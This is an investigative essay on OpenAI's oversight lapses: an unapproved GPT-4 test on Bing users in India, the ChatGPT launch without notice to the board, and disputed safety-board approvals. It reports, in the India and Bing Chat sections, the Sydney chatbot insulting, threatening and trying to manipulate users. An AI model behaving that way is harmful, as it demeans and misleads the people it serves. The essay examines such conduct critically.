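The director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, so OpenAI's managers had told her something. If Labenz is right, they had not made her understand how large an advance it was, and she had not heard how readily it helped with violent requests. He blames Altman if Altman failed to make clear that GPT-4 required attention. But Labenz never saw what Altman sent to the directors. The August feedback call suggests a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI's own staff had not yet grasped what they had built. The release was also five months away, and no known rule required managers to report test results on an unfinished model.

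The director knew that a strong new model existed and believed she could use it, but had not asked to. Labenz holds her responsible, saying "that's on you". Independent directors had little time and few staff, which makes the lapse easier to understand, but trying the model would have taken one evening.

Her response to the warning matters more. She made enquiries, but by Labenz's account she asked the team he had criticised, then broke off contact with him after hearing their opinion of his conduct. Whether he had been indiscreet had no bearing on whether the safety version worked. She could have asked him for the screenshots and had someone outside the red-team staff repeat the tests. She may have done something similar later without telling him, and nothing public shows what her internal enquiry found.

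## The test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, late 2022

In late 2022, around the time OpenAI removed Labenz from its red team, Microsoft let some Bing users in India talk to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI did not release the model until March 2023, and the DSB had not approved the test. The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed its main point.

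### A chatbot older than GPT-4

Microsoft had tested versions of the chatbot, code-named Sydney, on the public for some time. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokeswoman told The Verge that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, according to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023). The Verge dated the first public tests inside Bing to 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023). Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year", Semafor reported. Asked which markets, he answered "Mostly India and Indonesia", according to a reader's comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry.

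OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Indian users who talked to Sydney in 2021 were using a different model. Microsoft must have started using GPT-4 in the chatbot after August 2022, but it does not appear to have published the date. Kokotajlo placed the test in 2022, and Digital Trends placed the trials in India and Indonesia between November and January.

The number of users in the test does not appear to be public. Microsoft did not announce the test, so participants may not have known they were using an unreleased model.

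### What users in India reported

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot called Sofia. When she warned that she might report it, Sydney replied that no one would listen to her and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." It also called her idea of sharing screenshots futile. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the same thread, in which Sydney called itself "perfect and superior" and said it did not want her feedback.

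The customer service representative replied by asking whether the post was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus reports finding another complaint, from 5 December, in which Sydney mixed emoticons with attempts to make the user doubt plain facts. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison links to an archived copy of the November thread.

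Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. But the date of the post is good evidence that they were, because a hoaxer in November 2022 would have had to guess at the temper Sydney became famous for in February 2023.

The posts show that Sydney was insulting people in India in late 2022, but other evidence is needed to tell whether GPT-4 wrote the replies. They resemble what American users saw the following February, when Bing Chat did run on GPT-4. However, the older and newer versions may have shared standing instructions as well as a name, and such instructions strongly shape a chatbot's manner.

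### Kokotajlo's allegation and Microsoft's two answers

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. On 4 June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for protection for staff who warn about risks. Kevin Roose of The New York Times interviewed him for an article about the letter, and the NZ Herald republished the article.

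Kokotajlo told Roose that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down, and he gave the India test as an example. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing on trial there contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. He also said that the DSB found out through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching more widely. (The article shortens the DSB's name to "the board" at this point, which is easy to mistake for OpenAI's directors.)

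This evidence was thin, because Kokotajlo did not claim first-hand knowledge of the test or the missing approval, and the article did not identify his informants. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted on the day of the letter that this was his only specific complaint, but suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories said so little. Kokotajlo had been ready to give up shares worth about $1.7 million rather than sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which suggests he was sincere, but his informants could still have been mistaken.

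In the same article, Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed the claims. Roose paraphrased him as saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft withdrew the denial within weeks. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, the Times reported that the company had confirmed testing the early version of Bing in India without the DSB's approval. Roose called such a public walkback "very rare" and said that not everyone at Microsoft had known, or had wanted to say, that the company had bypassed the DSB and used OpenAI's model.

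Microsoft's confirmation is far stronger evidence than the allegation, because the company had nothing to gain from making it. The earlier denial may have been an honest mistake. Microsoft had said in 2023 that Sydney ran on earlier models, which was true of the first tests in India. A spokesman who relied on that statement without asking the engineers about late 2022 would have said roughly what Shaw said.

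### The approval by a "predecessor"

Shaw's mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to the British government the previous October that the DSB had been operating since 2021. If that is correct, the DSB had no predecessor in early 2023.

Both statements could be true if the companies changed the panel without changing its rules. Microsoft wrote that it had established the DSB's "processes" in 2021, so an earlier committee could have followed them before taking the name Deployment Safety Board. But no public document describes such a committee, and Shaw was wrong about India in the same statement.

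The approval Shaw described was for the 2023 release, so it cannot have covered people in India who were using the model before then.

### Whether Microsoft broke the joint procedure

Under the published wording, the test breached the requirement for DSB approval. GPT-4 was above the threshold, Bing users in India were members of the public, and Microsoft has confirmed that it did not have the DSB's approval.

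An unpublished exemption for small tests would still clear Microsoft, and the rules may have been looser in 2022 than when the companies described them a year later. But Microsoft's first answer to the allegation counts against an exemption. If the test had needed no approval, Shaw could simply have told Roose so. He said instead that no OpenAI model was involved, which is what a company would say if it accepted that an OpenAI model needed review. (He may not have known the rules, of course.)

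Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the test in May 2026. She said that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that following a reliable process mattered as a precedent, according to TechCrunch's article on the trial, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Labenz had reached much the same view of GPT-4 in 2022.

Her concession limits the charge to one about procedure, not about a dangerous model. Skipping a review matters even when the model turns out to be fairly harmless, because nobody knows that for certain before testing it. A company that has let a partner skip the review once will also find it harder to insist on it the next time, when the model is stronger and the launch date is close. The direct harm from skipping the review of a fairly harmless model may still be small, particularly if Kokotajlo is right that reviews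 seldom changed anything.

### What OpenAI's managers knew

OpenAI's managers must have known that Microsoft was building a search product with GPT-4, because OpenAI had supplied the model. But they may not have known that the product already had users. GPT-4 ran on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft's engineers could in principle have opened the chatbot to a few people in India without telling anyone at OpenAI.

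The OpenAI employees Kokotajlo mentioned suspected the test, and the DSB, on which OpenAI had a say, learned of it from the reports of strange behaviour. Kokotajlo did not date those reports. If they were the complaints from India, members of the DSB may have known by December 2022 that the chatbot was abusing users, and they allowed a larger launch anyway. If they were the news stories of February 2023, the DSB learned of the problem when everyone else did, and its only failing was not halting a launch already under way, which would be much less serious.

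Accounts of Altman's role come from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. The Journal published an excerpt in March 2025, and two summaries of it describe his role differently. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test without the DSB's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had run it without approval.

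The difference matters because allowing a test means knowing about it beforehand and having some power to stop it. The narrower version is safer because it is consistent with Altman having no authority over Microsoft's staff, and it requires only that he learned of the missing approval at some point and kept quiet. Neither version establishes when he learned of it.

### When the directors found out

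Both summaries report that Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval, and list his silence among the reasons they came to distrust him. At least one director must therefore have learned of it from someone other than Altman before the dismissal in November 2023. Neither summary identifies the source or gives a date. The directors may have heard earlier that Microsoft was trying something in India, since the summaries mention only his silence about the missing approval.

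Tasha McCauley's testimony supports the general complaint, but Piedmont Exedra's report on it does not mention India. Jurors at the 2026 trial watched parts of her video deposition, in which she said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to the report.

Another report of her testimony, which the website SarkariForms reposted, does mention India but names the wrong model. According to that report, she described a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review "before its launch in India". OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo a year after the India test, so the reporter probably merged two separate complaints. She may well have raised both, but the report doesn't establish when she or any other director heard about the 2022 test.

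The directors had a stronger claim to know about the missing approval than about the test itself. The test was Microsoft's and apparently small, and directors who meet occasionally cannot follow every experiment by a partner. But the DSB gave OpenAI its formal say over Microsoft's launches, and Microsoft had just shown that it could ignore the DSB. In early 2023 the directors were also voting on Microsoft's $10 billion investment. If Altman knew by then that Microsoft had bypassed the DSB, the directors needed to hear it before they voted.

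### The warning to Microsoft and the launch of Bing Chat

Before Microsoft opened Bing Chat in February 2023, OpenAI warned it about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. An agency story on the same report, carried by Lokmat Times, adds that only a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the model's inner workings. Most Microsoft staff working with GPT-4 would therefore have depended on OpenAI to tell them how it was likely to misbehave.

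The warning seems inconsistent with Shaw's statement that a joint body approved the release. If approval was necessary, OpenAI could have voted against the launch instead of advising Microsoft to be careful. OpenAI may have given the warning early and then approved the launch once Microsoft had improved the product. It may also have been reluctant to obstruct a partner that was investing so much.

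Within days of the launch, users were publishing conversations much like Gupta's. Bing Chat mistook the date for February 2022, told one person that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was not yet showing, and would not accept correction. According to *Bing Unbound*, it threatened users after finding their tweets about probing its secrets. In a long conversation with Roose, who later reported Kokotajlo's allegation, it said that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The New York Times put the exchange on its front page.

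Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, blamed very long chats, and the company capped their length. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, another executive, told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

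Their argument has some force, but a public trial can reveal a problem only if someone reads the complaints. Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab, and Gupta had reported the behaviour on the company's own website about eleven weeks before the launch. Parakhin first wrote that the trials had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. He explained that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible AI issues.

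### Whether a DSB review would have caught it

A review before the India test would probably not have found the hostility. The DSB examined models, but much of Sydney's behaviour depended on the product's persona, standing instructions and long conversations. GPT-4's outside testers specialised in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, which would not have led them to spend an hour arguing with a search chatbot.

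Arithmetic also supports Scott's point about the lab, at least for ordinary testing. If one normal conversation in 1,000 turns hostile, testers who hold 200 conversations have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a hostile one, and they need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. But testers can provoke a chatbot on purpose. If provocation raises the rate to one conversation in 20, they need only about 60 for the same 95 per cent chance. In Gupta's case, an unflattering comparison with a robot was enough provocation. Microsoft had reason to try this kind of test, because in 2016 it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day of its launch after users goaded it into racist remarks.

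If Shaw was right that a joint body reviewed the 2023 release of Bing Chat, then the chatbot passed a review and misbehaved anyway. A similar review of the test in India, a few months earlier and with less evidence to go on, would probably not have done better.

Even so, a review could have changed what happened after the test began. The DSB would have known that the public was using GPT-4, and its members from OpenAI could have asked to see the complaints, whether or not Microsoft's team was reading them. They might have asked for a cap on the length of conversations, which Microsoft introduced only after its embarrassment in February. The file for the full launch could also have contained the results from India, including Gupta's post.

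Mowshowitz gives another reason to review even a small test beforehand. Developers train later models on text from the internet, so Sydney's published conversations may have taught those models to imitate it, and ending a test would not undo that. This is plausible, but it applies mainly to the February launch, which generated far more published text than a few forum threads from India.

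## ChatGPT's launch and what the board was told, November 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week after Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's forum. Unlike the test in India, this was OpenAI's own release, and its managers planned it. The dispute is over whether they told the outside directors beforehand and whether they should have.

Helen Toner made the complaint public on 28 May 2024 in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her first example was ChatGPT. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. She did not say that Altman had given anyone a false answer about the launch, so this example was an accusation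 of withholding information.

### What three directors said under oath

Toner repeated the claim under oath in a pretrial deposition, and jurors in Musk's suit watched the video on 6 May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that she found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said this had not surprised her, because she was used to the directors knowing little. It led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

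Tasha McCauley confirmed the claim. In deposition extracts published by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer read her six incidents and asked whether each was among those that led the directors to dismiss Altman. One was Altman's "failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release", and she answered "Yes". The lawyer chose the wording, so her answer does not show how she heard about the launch or what notice she had expected.

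Shivon Zilis, who testified in person on the day jurors watched Toner's video, went further, saying that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". Robertson and colleagues reported that this was the first concern about Altman she raised inside OpenAI. She was almost certainly describing a complaint that the directors made after the launch, because she called it a "massive thing", and hardly anyone thought so until it was over. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) instead connects her testimony with turmoil "as the company prepared" for the release, which would mean that directors knew about it in advance.

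Zilis left the board in March 2023. If she raised that complaint as a director, she did so within about four months of the launch, well before the other directors needed reasons for dismissing Altman. No emails or minutes from those months have emerged to confirm this.

All three witnesses may be biased. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and have had to defend that decision since. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, and OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly confronted her with differences between her testimony and her earlier deposition. But she had no part in the dismissal and sent Altman a sympathetic text message after it. Her interests differ from those of the other two, which makes the agreement among all three more persuasive.

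### Which of the nine directors knew

Entrepreneur magazine listed Altman among the directors who were unaware of the launch, though he announced it on Twitter himself. Toner's complaint can apply only to the six directors who did not work at OpenAI, and the evidence about them is uneven.

| Director | Knew beforehand? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | Announced the launch himself |
| Brockman and Sutskever | Almost certainly | Senior executives of the company |
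| Toner | No | Her own sworn account |
| McCauley | Apparently not | Her sworn answer that Altman did not inform the board |
| Zilis | Apparently not | Her sworn complaint about the lack of communication |
| D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd | Unknown | Only what other directors have said about the board as a whole |

Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd do not appear to have said publicly whether anyone told them about the launch in advance. Hoffman is the most likely to have known, since he had been writing a book with GPT-4 since the summer and may have heard about the launch informally. Even if he did, the complaint would stand, because mentioning the launch to one director is not the same as notifying the board.

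The outside directors knew a good deal about OpenAI's other models. Heath reports that Toner said in her deposition that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. On 1 October, Altman also emailed the directors about a planned release. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through Musk's suit. Altman wanted to create a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", meaning the rival company Stability AI. He added that the directors would discuss the company's wider strategy on open models at their next meeting.

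The email helps Altman in one respect, because it shows him telling directors about a future release and being frank about the competitive motive. But it also makes it harder to explain why directors weren't told about ChatGPT. GPT-3 was older and weaker than the model behind ChatGPT, yet Altman still emailed directors about its successor. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off. This is a good reason to consult directors more carefully about an open model, but it doesn't justify leaving them uninformed about a chatbot.

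### The case that nobody needed to tell them

The launch seemed minor inside OpenAI, where staff called it a "low-key research preview". Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. Some who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Willison (2023) quotes these details from an article in The Atlantic.

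The technology was not new either. Since March 2022, OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, through its API, a service that lets developers build a model into their own programs. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, considered ChatGPT a safer and better aligned version of something already public, and wondered why its launch was "such a big deal". His remark appears in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay that accepts Toner's claim as true but doubts that it shows misconduct. The essay argues that it would do so only if the directors had set a clear expectation about notice and Altman had then broken it, but nobody has published such a rule.

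On this view, Toner's complaint is persuasive mainly in hindsight. A chief executive cannot report everything to directors who spend a few hours a week on the job, and on 29 November ChatGPT looked like a new way to use an existing model. If 20,000 people had tried it out of curiosity and then stopped using it, probably nobody would have asked what the directors knew.

The decision to launch ChatGPT was less routine than its nickname suggests. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that managers told staff not to present it as a product launch, yet some employees worried that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product. Altman went ahead, partly to see how ordinary people would use the technology and partly to beat a competitor to market. Willison notes that Forbes later reported OpenAI had nearly decided against releasing ChatGPT. If so, managers had weighed real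 arguments on both sides, which a director could reasonably have wanted to hear.

The earlier API release also reached a narrower group. Developers had to register and connect the model to their own software, while anyone could open ChatGPT in a browser. On launch day, VentureBeat reported that a user had already got it to write about the health benefits of crushed glass in the style of nonfiction. A developer might have got the same answer from GPT-3.5 months earlier, but OpenAI was now offering the model to people who knew much less about how often it was wrong.

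In his announcement, Altman wrote that talking to computers in ordinary language was going to be "a big deal", but he described ChatGPT as an early demonstration with many limitations. That description supports his later statement that he did not foresee what happened. The announcement also shows that he saw the launch as an early step towards something important, the kind of thing one would expect a chief executive to mention to the directors.

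### What Altman and OpenAI replied

Altman answered Toner in an interview the day after the podcast came out. He said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection, but his comments about ChatGPT do not contradict her. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT had a low-key label, that GPT-3.5 had been available for eight months, and that "we did not expect what happened to happen."

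He added that he and his colleagues had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". This is the nearest he came to a denial, and its meaning depends on what the plan contained. He then said that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 long before and was working out how to release it gradually. If the plan included a chatbot running on a weaker model, the directors may have heard about something like ChatGPT without realising it was about to launch. If it covered only GPT-4, they would not have learned about ChatGPT from those discussions. Minutes of the board's meetings that autumn might show what the plan covered, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

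The company's reply avoided the subject. OpenAI had no immediate comment when Bloomberg asked, and Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, told the podcast that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", according to the South China Morning Post. Taylor also cited an outside review, which had concluded that the directors did not dismiss Altman over product safety, as PYMNTS reported. That conclusion concerns their motives in November 2023 and has no bearing on whether they received notice a year earlier. (Taylor and another new director later published a longer reply to Toner and McCauley, which relied on the same review, according to The Decoder.)

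Neither Altman nor OpenAI claims to have told the outside directors about the launch in advance, so Toner's factual claim is well supported, at least for the board as a whole. The remaining disagreement is about whether the launch warranted advance notice to the board.

### Why expected size is a poor test

Gary Marcus, the AI researcher, called the directors' ignorance "insane" in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. McCauley was more measured at the trial. "Our mandate was to be able to oversee the for-profit underneath us," she said, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, and the directors mainly did that by relying on the information they received. A model begins to affect the public when it launches, so directors of a nonprofit with a safety mission can hardly judge how the company treats the public if they do not know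 what it has released.

Toner also set a low standard. She said the directors had no advance notice, but did not say that Altman needed their approval or advice. A two-sentence email would have been enough. The lack of a written rule is a good defence against the charge that Altman broke one, but a weaker answer to Toner's conclusion that he did not want to help the directors oversee the company. Altman sat on the board himself and had emailed it about a less capable model eight weeks earlier, so he had some idea of what the other directors would want to know.

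The directors also had a financial reason to pay attention. OpenAI had been negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft since the summer. Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the money, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. The lawyers also allege that after the launch Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, urged Altman to offer a paid version. These are one side's allegations, and they do not establish that OpenAI released ChatGPT to earn money. But the directors would soon have to vote on the investment, and a research preview that could become a product was relevant to that decision.

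ChatGPT's early growth is the strongest evidence against judging launches by their expected audience. Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days. This was ten times the highest guess in the betting pool, in less time than the guess allowed.

If OpenAI had required managers to tell the directors about any launch they expected to attract more than 200,000 people in its first week, the directors would have heard nothing about ChatGPT. The highest bet in the pool was 100,000, yet the launch reached five times the limit within the week. A limit of 50,000 might have worked, but only if managers had listened to the optimists. The other bets are not public, and a typical one may have been far lower.

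The people betting worked at OpenAI and knew the product, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the bad forecast. Demand for a new kind of product is hard to predict, and a rule that depends on predicting it will tend to fail for the launches that matter most. The managers who make the forecast would also have to send the notice, and even an honest, busy manager is likely to settle on the estimate that avoids extra work.

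A better rule would use facts that managers know before the launch, such as whether the public can use the system and whether the launch gives a new group of people access to a model. ChatGPT met both conditions, regardless of how many users anyone expected. The test in India would have met them too, although OpenAI's managers could have reported it only if Microsoft had told them. This rule would produce more notices, and directors might stop reading them if every small update counted. Limiting the rule to new products and new groups of users would keep the number manageable, and each notice could be a short paragraph.

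Telling the board in advance probably would not have stopped or delayed ChatGPT. The outside directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and would have had little reason to object to a weaker model that was expected to reach at most 100,000 people. They might have asked about the worried employees or the race with a competitor. Leaving them out therefore did little immediate harm to safety and mostly damaged their trust in Altman.

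### Whether the DSB reviewed ChatGPT

A Local News Matters report on Toner's testimony could give the impression that ChatGPT skipped a required safety review. It said that after the release of "ChatGPT-4" she was concerned that the board "did not know about it beforehand", and that she learned Microsoft had released a version without the DSB's approval. No product was called "ChatGPT-4" at the time of either event. The report appears to have combined two separate incidents, since the first claim closely matches her complaint about ChatGPT and the second matches the test of GPT-4 in India.

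There is no evidence that ChatGPT crossed a DSB threshold. OpenAI counted GPT-4 as the first model eligible for review, and the lawyer's questions to McCauley also suggest that ChatGPT did not need review. The lawyer listed six incidents, three of which concerned safety approvals: the India test, a set of improvements to GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo. When asking about ChatGPT, the lawyer mentioned only the failure to inform the board. A lawyer assembling complaints against Altman would have had good reason to include a missed review if there had been one.

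Without the thresholds, this is only an inference, but it is plausible because giving GPT-3.5 a chat interface expanded access to it much more than its capabilities. The DSB may still have reviewed ChatGPT voluntarily. Toner recalled its procedures becoming "less slapdash" over time, which suggests its early work was informal and may have left few records. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have said whether the DSB reviewed ChatGPT.

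## Disputed statements about safety approvals: GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo

Altman allegedly made untrue statements about the DSB on two occasions, apart from the directors' complaint that he had told them nothing about ChatGPT. According to Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, he told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had said a new model could skip the DSB. She checked with the company's chief lawyer and heard something different.

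People can reasonably disagree about whether the ChatGPT launch was important enough to mention. These two cases are more clear-cut because whether the DSB had approved a feature and whether the lawyer had given an opinion are questions of fact.

### Three enhancements and one approval

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book, calls the additions "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved all three, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. TBPN Digest (2025) adds that she found out by asking for documentation. The digest is carelessly written (it calls McCauley "McCamey"), but Hagey also reports that Toner asked for the documents.

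Given when OpenAI trained GPT-4, "winter 2022" must mean the winter that began in December 2022. Altman was therefore probably describing features of an unreleased model that was the first to need the DSB's approval, so few people at OpenAI can have had much experience of what an approval covered.

Neither summary identifies the enhancements or explains what happened to the two that lacked approval. The DSB's rule applied to releases, so OpenAI broke it only if it gave outsiders an unapproved feature. If OpenAI held the two features back until the DSB agreed, the review worked as intended, and the problem was that the directors had a false belief about the approvals.

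That damage could still be serious. According to the digest, Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky the GPT models were. They wanted to add a safety expert to the board, but Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, and the directors deadlocked for a year over whom to choose. Directors without technical knowledge can't easily tell whether a feature is dangerous, but they can ask whether the DSB approved it and understand the answer. A wrong answer deprives them of the one check they can carry out themselves.

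Toner made a broader claim in the May 2024 podcast interview, where, according to Fortune (2024), she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She said that on multiple occasions he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. She did not name the processes. The three enhancements fit her description closely, but they are one occasion. In the India case, Altman is accused of keeping quiet, and in the GPT-4 Turbo case, he was allegedly talking to Murati, not to the directors. The public evidence that he misinformed the directors repeatedly is therefore weaker than the evidence that he did so once.

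The evidence for the one occasion is reasonably good. Hagey's story is specific and includes a number that OpenAI could easily correct from its own files. A lawyer also included a set of GPT-4 improvements among the incidents read to McCauley in her deposition, which suggests that Toner was not the only person with this complaint. But the documents Toner saw are not public, and Hagey's account is journalism, which is not tested in court the way a witness's testimony is.

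### What a missing document can prove

A search that found only one approval document does not quite prove that the DSB never approved the other two features. Toner has described the DSB's early procedures as slapdash, so the board may have approved features in a meeting without recording it. The summary of Hagey's excerpt states flatly that the DSB had approved only one. Hagey or her informants evidently ruled out unrecorded approvals, but the summary does not explain how.

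Altman may also have misunderstood what the DSB had decided. If a manager had told him that the review of GPT-4 went well, he might have assumed that approval of the model covered everything OpenAI planned to add to it. Or a DSB member might have said informally that the features looked fine, and Altman might have taken this for a vote.

Both explanations are plausible, particularly for a new process. Either would clear Altman of lying, but not of carelessness. He told the directors that a formal body had made a formal decision, and he could have asked for the documents Toner later requested. The directors had no staff to check this for him. If the features were controversial enough for the directors to discuss, he had good reason to check his facts before the meeting.

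Altman does not appear to have answered this allegation in public, beyond his general disagreement with Toner's interview in 2024.

### The legal opinion on GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. It was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents. Murati's testimony concerns a conversation about whether it needed to go to the DSB, and jurors in Musk's suit watched her describe it in a video deposition on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported her account for The Verge:

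1. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had determined that the new model did not need to go through the DSB.
2. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, or chief lawyer.
3. She found what she called a "misalignment". In her words, "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing."
4. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the DSB.

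A lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth. She answered "No."

Peters refers only to a new model and "one of OpenAI's GPT models". The model's name comes from Ilya Sutskever's deposition in the same case on 1 October 2025. Before the dismissal, Sutskever had sent the independent directors a memo with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer asked him about that section and called it "the Turbo matter". The conversation, the two people and the disputed opinion all match, so Murati was almost certainly talking about GPT-4 Turbo.

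Sutskever's memo supports her story but isn't an independent source for it. He testified that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about the matter. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," he said. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a DSB review, he said he had thought he knew at the time but now realised he had not. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

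Everything public about Altman's statement therefore comes from Murati. She is a good witness, since she took part in both conversations, spoke under oath and had screenshots. But she also has interests of her own, having left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, could confirm or correct her, but he does not appear to have given a public account.

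Altman's alleged statement briefly misled one of his executives. The directors heard about it later from Sutskever's memo and perhaps from Murati. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors were a significant factor in their decision to dismiss Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

The directors seem to have checked this story less carefully than Toner had checked the one about the enhancements. Sutskever recalled no discussion with them about speaking to the people his memo named, though they may have questioned Kwon without telling Sutskever. If they relied on the memo and on Murati, they accepted a secondhand account of Kwon's view when they could have asked him, roughly the mistake Murati had avoided.

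### Whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo

Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a DSB review, and some coverage repeats the claim. Murati's testimony suggests otherwise.

| Claim | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model went through the DSB | Murati, as Peters reports | Sworn, from her own actions |
| OpenAI released it without review | Musk's lawyers | Argument by one side |
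| Unknown whether it went through the DSB | Sutskever | Sworn, with no direct knowledge |
| It needed review before a launch in India | A news report on McCauley's testimony | Probably a merger of two incidents |

Murati's account is the strongest. She was in charge of the technology, says she sent the model to the DSB herself, and had no obvious reason to invent a review that makes Altman's statement look less harmful. A lawyer's contention is not evidence, and this one may be an inference from Altman's alleged remark. Somebody who knew he had called the review unnecessary could easily assume it never took place.

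OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever whether he knew if GPT-4 Turbo "actually went through the DSB". A lawyer who believed it had would naturally ask this, but the question is no more evidence than the other side's contention.

Microsoft told the British government that the joint process had covered several frontier models. It said this 11 days before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, which could have been one of them, so the statement is weak evidence that the process covered GPT-4 Turbo.

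The timing remains somewhat uncertain because Peters paraphrases this part of the testimony, and "went through" does not establish when the review finished. OpenAI gave developers a preview of GPT-4 Turbo on the day of the announcement, which counted as a deployment under the published wording. If the DSB began its review in October and decided in December, Murati would be right that the model went through the DSB, and Musk's lawyers would be right that OpenAI released it first. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published a dated decision, which would settle the matter.

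The link to India, which comes from a Business Insider report of McCauley's testimony, is easier to dismiss. The two events were a year apart, and the test in India was Microsoft's, whereas Murati described a question about OpenAI's own release that its lawyers had supposedly answered. The lawyer who questioned McCauley also treated them as separate incidents.

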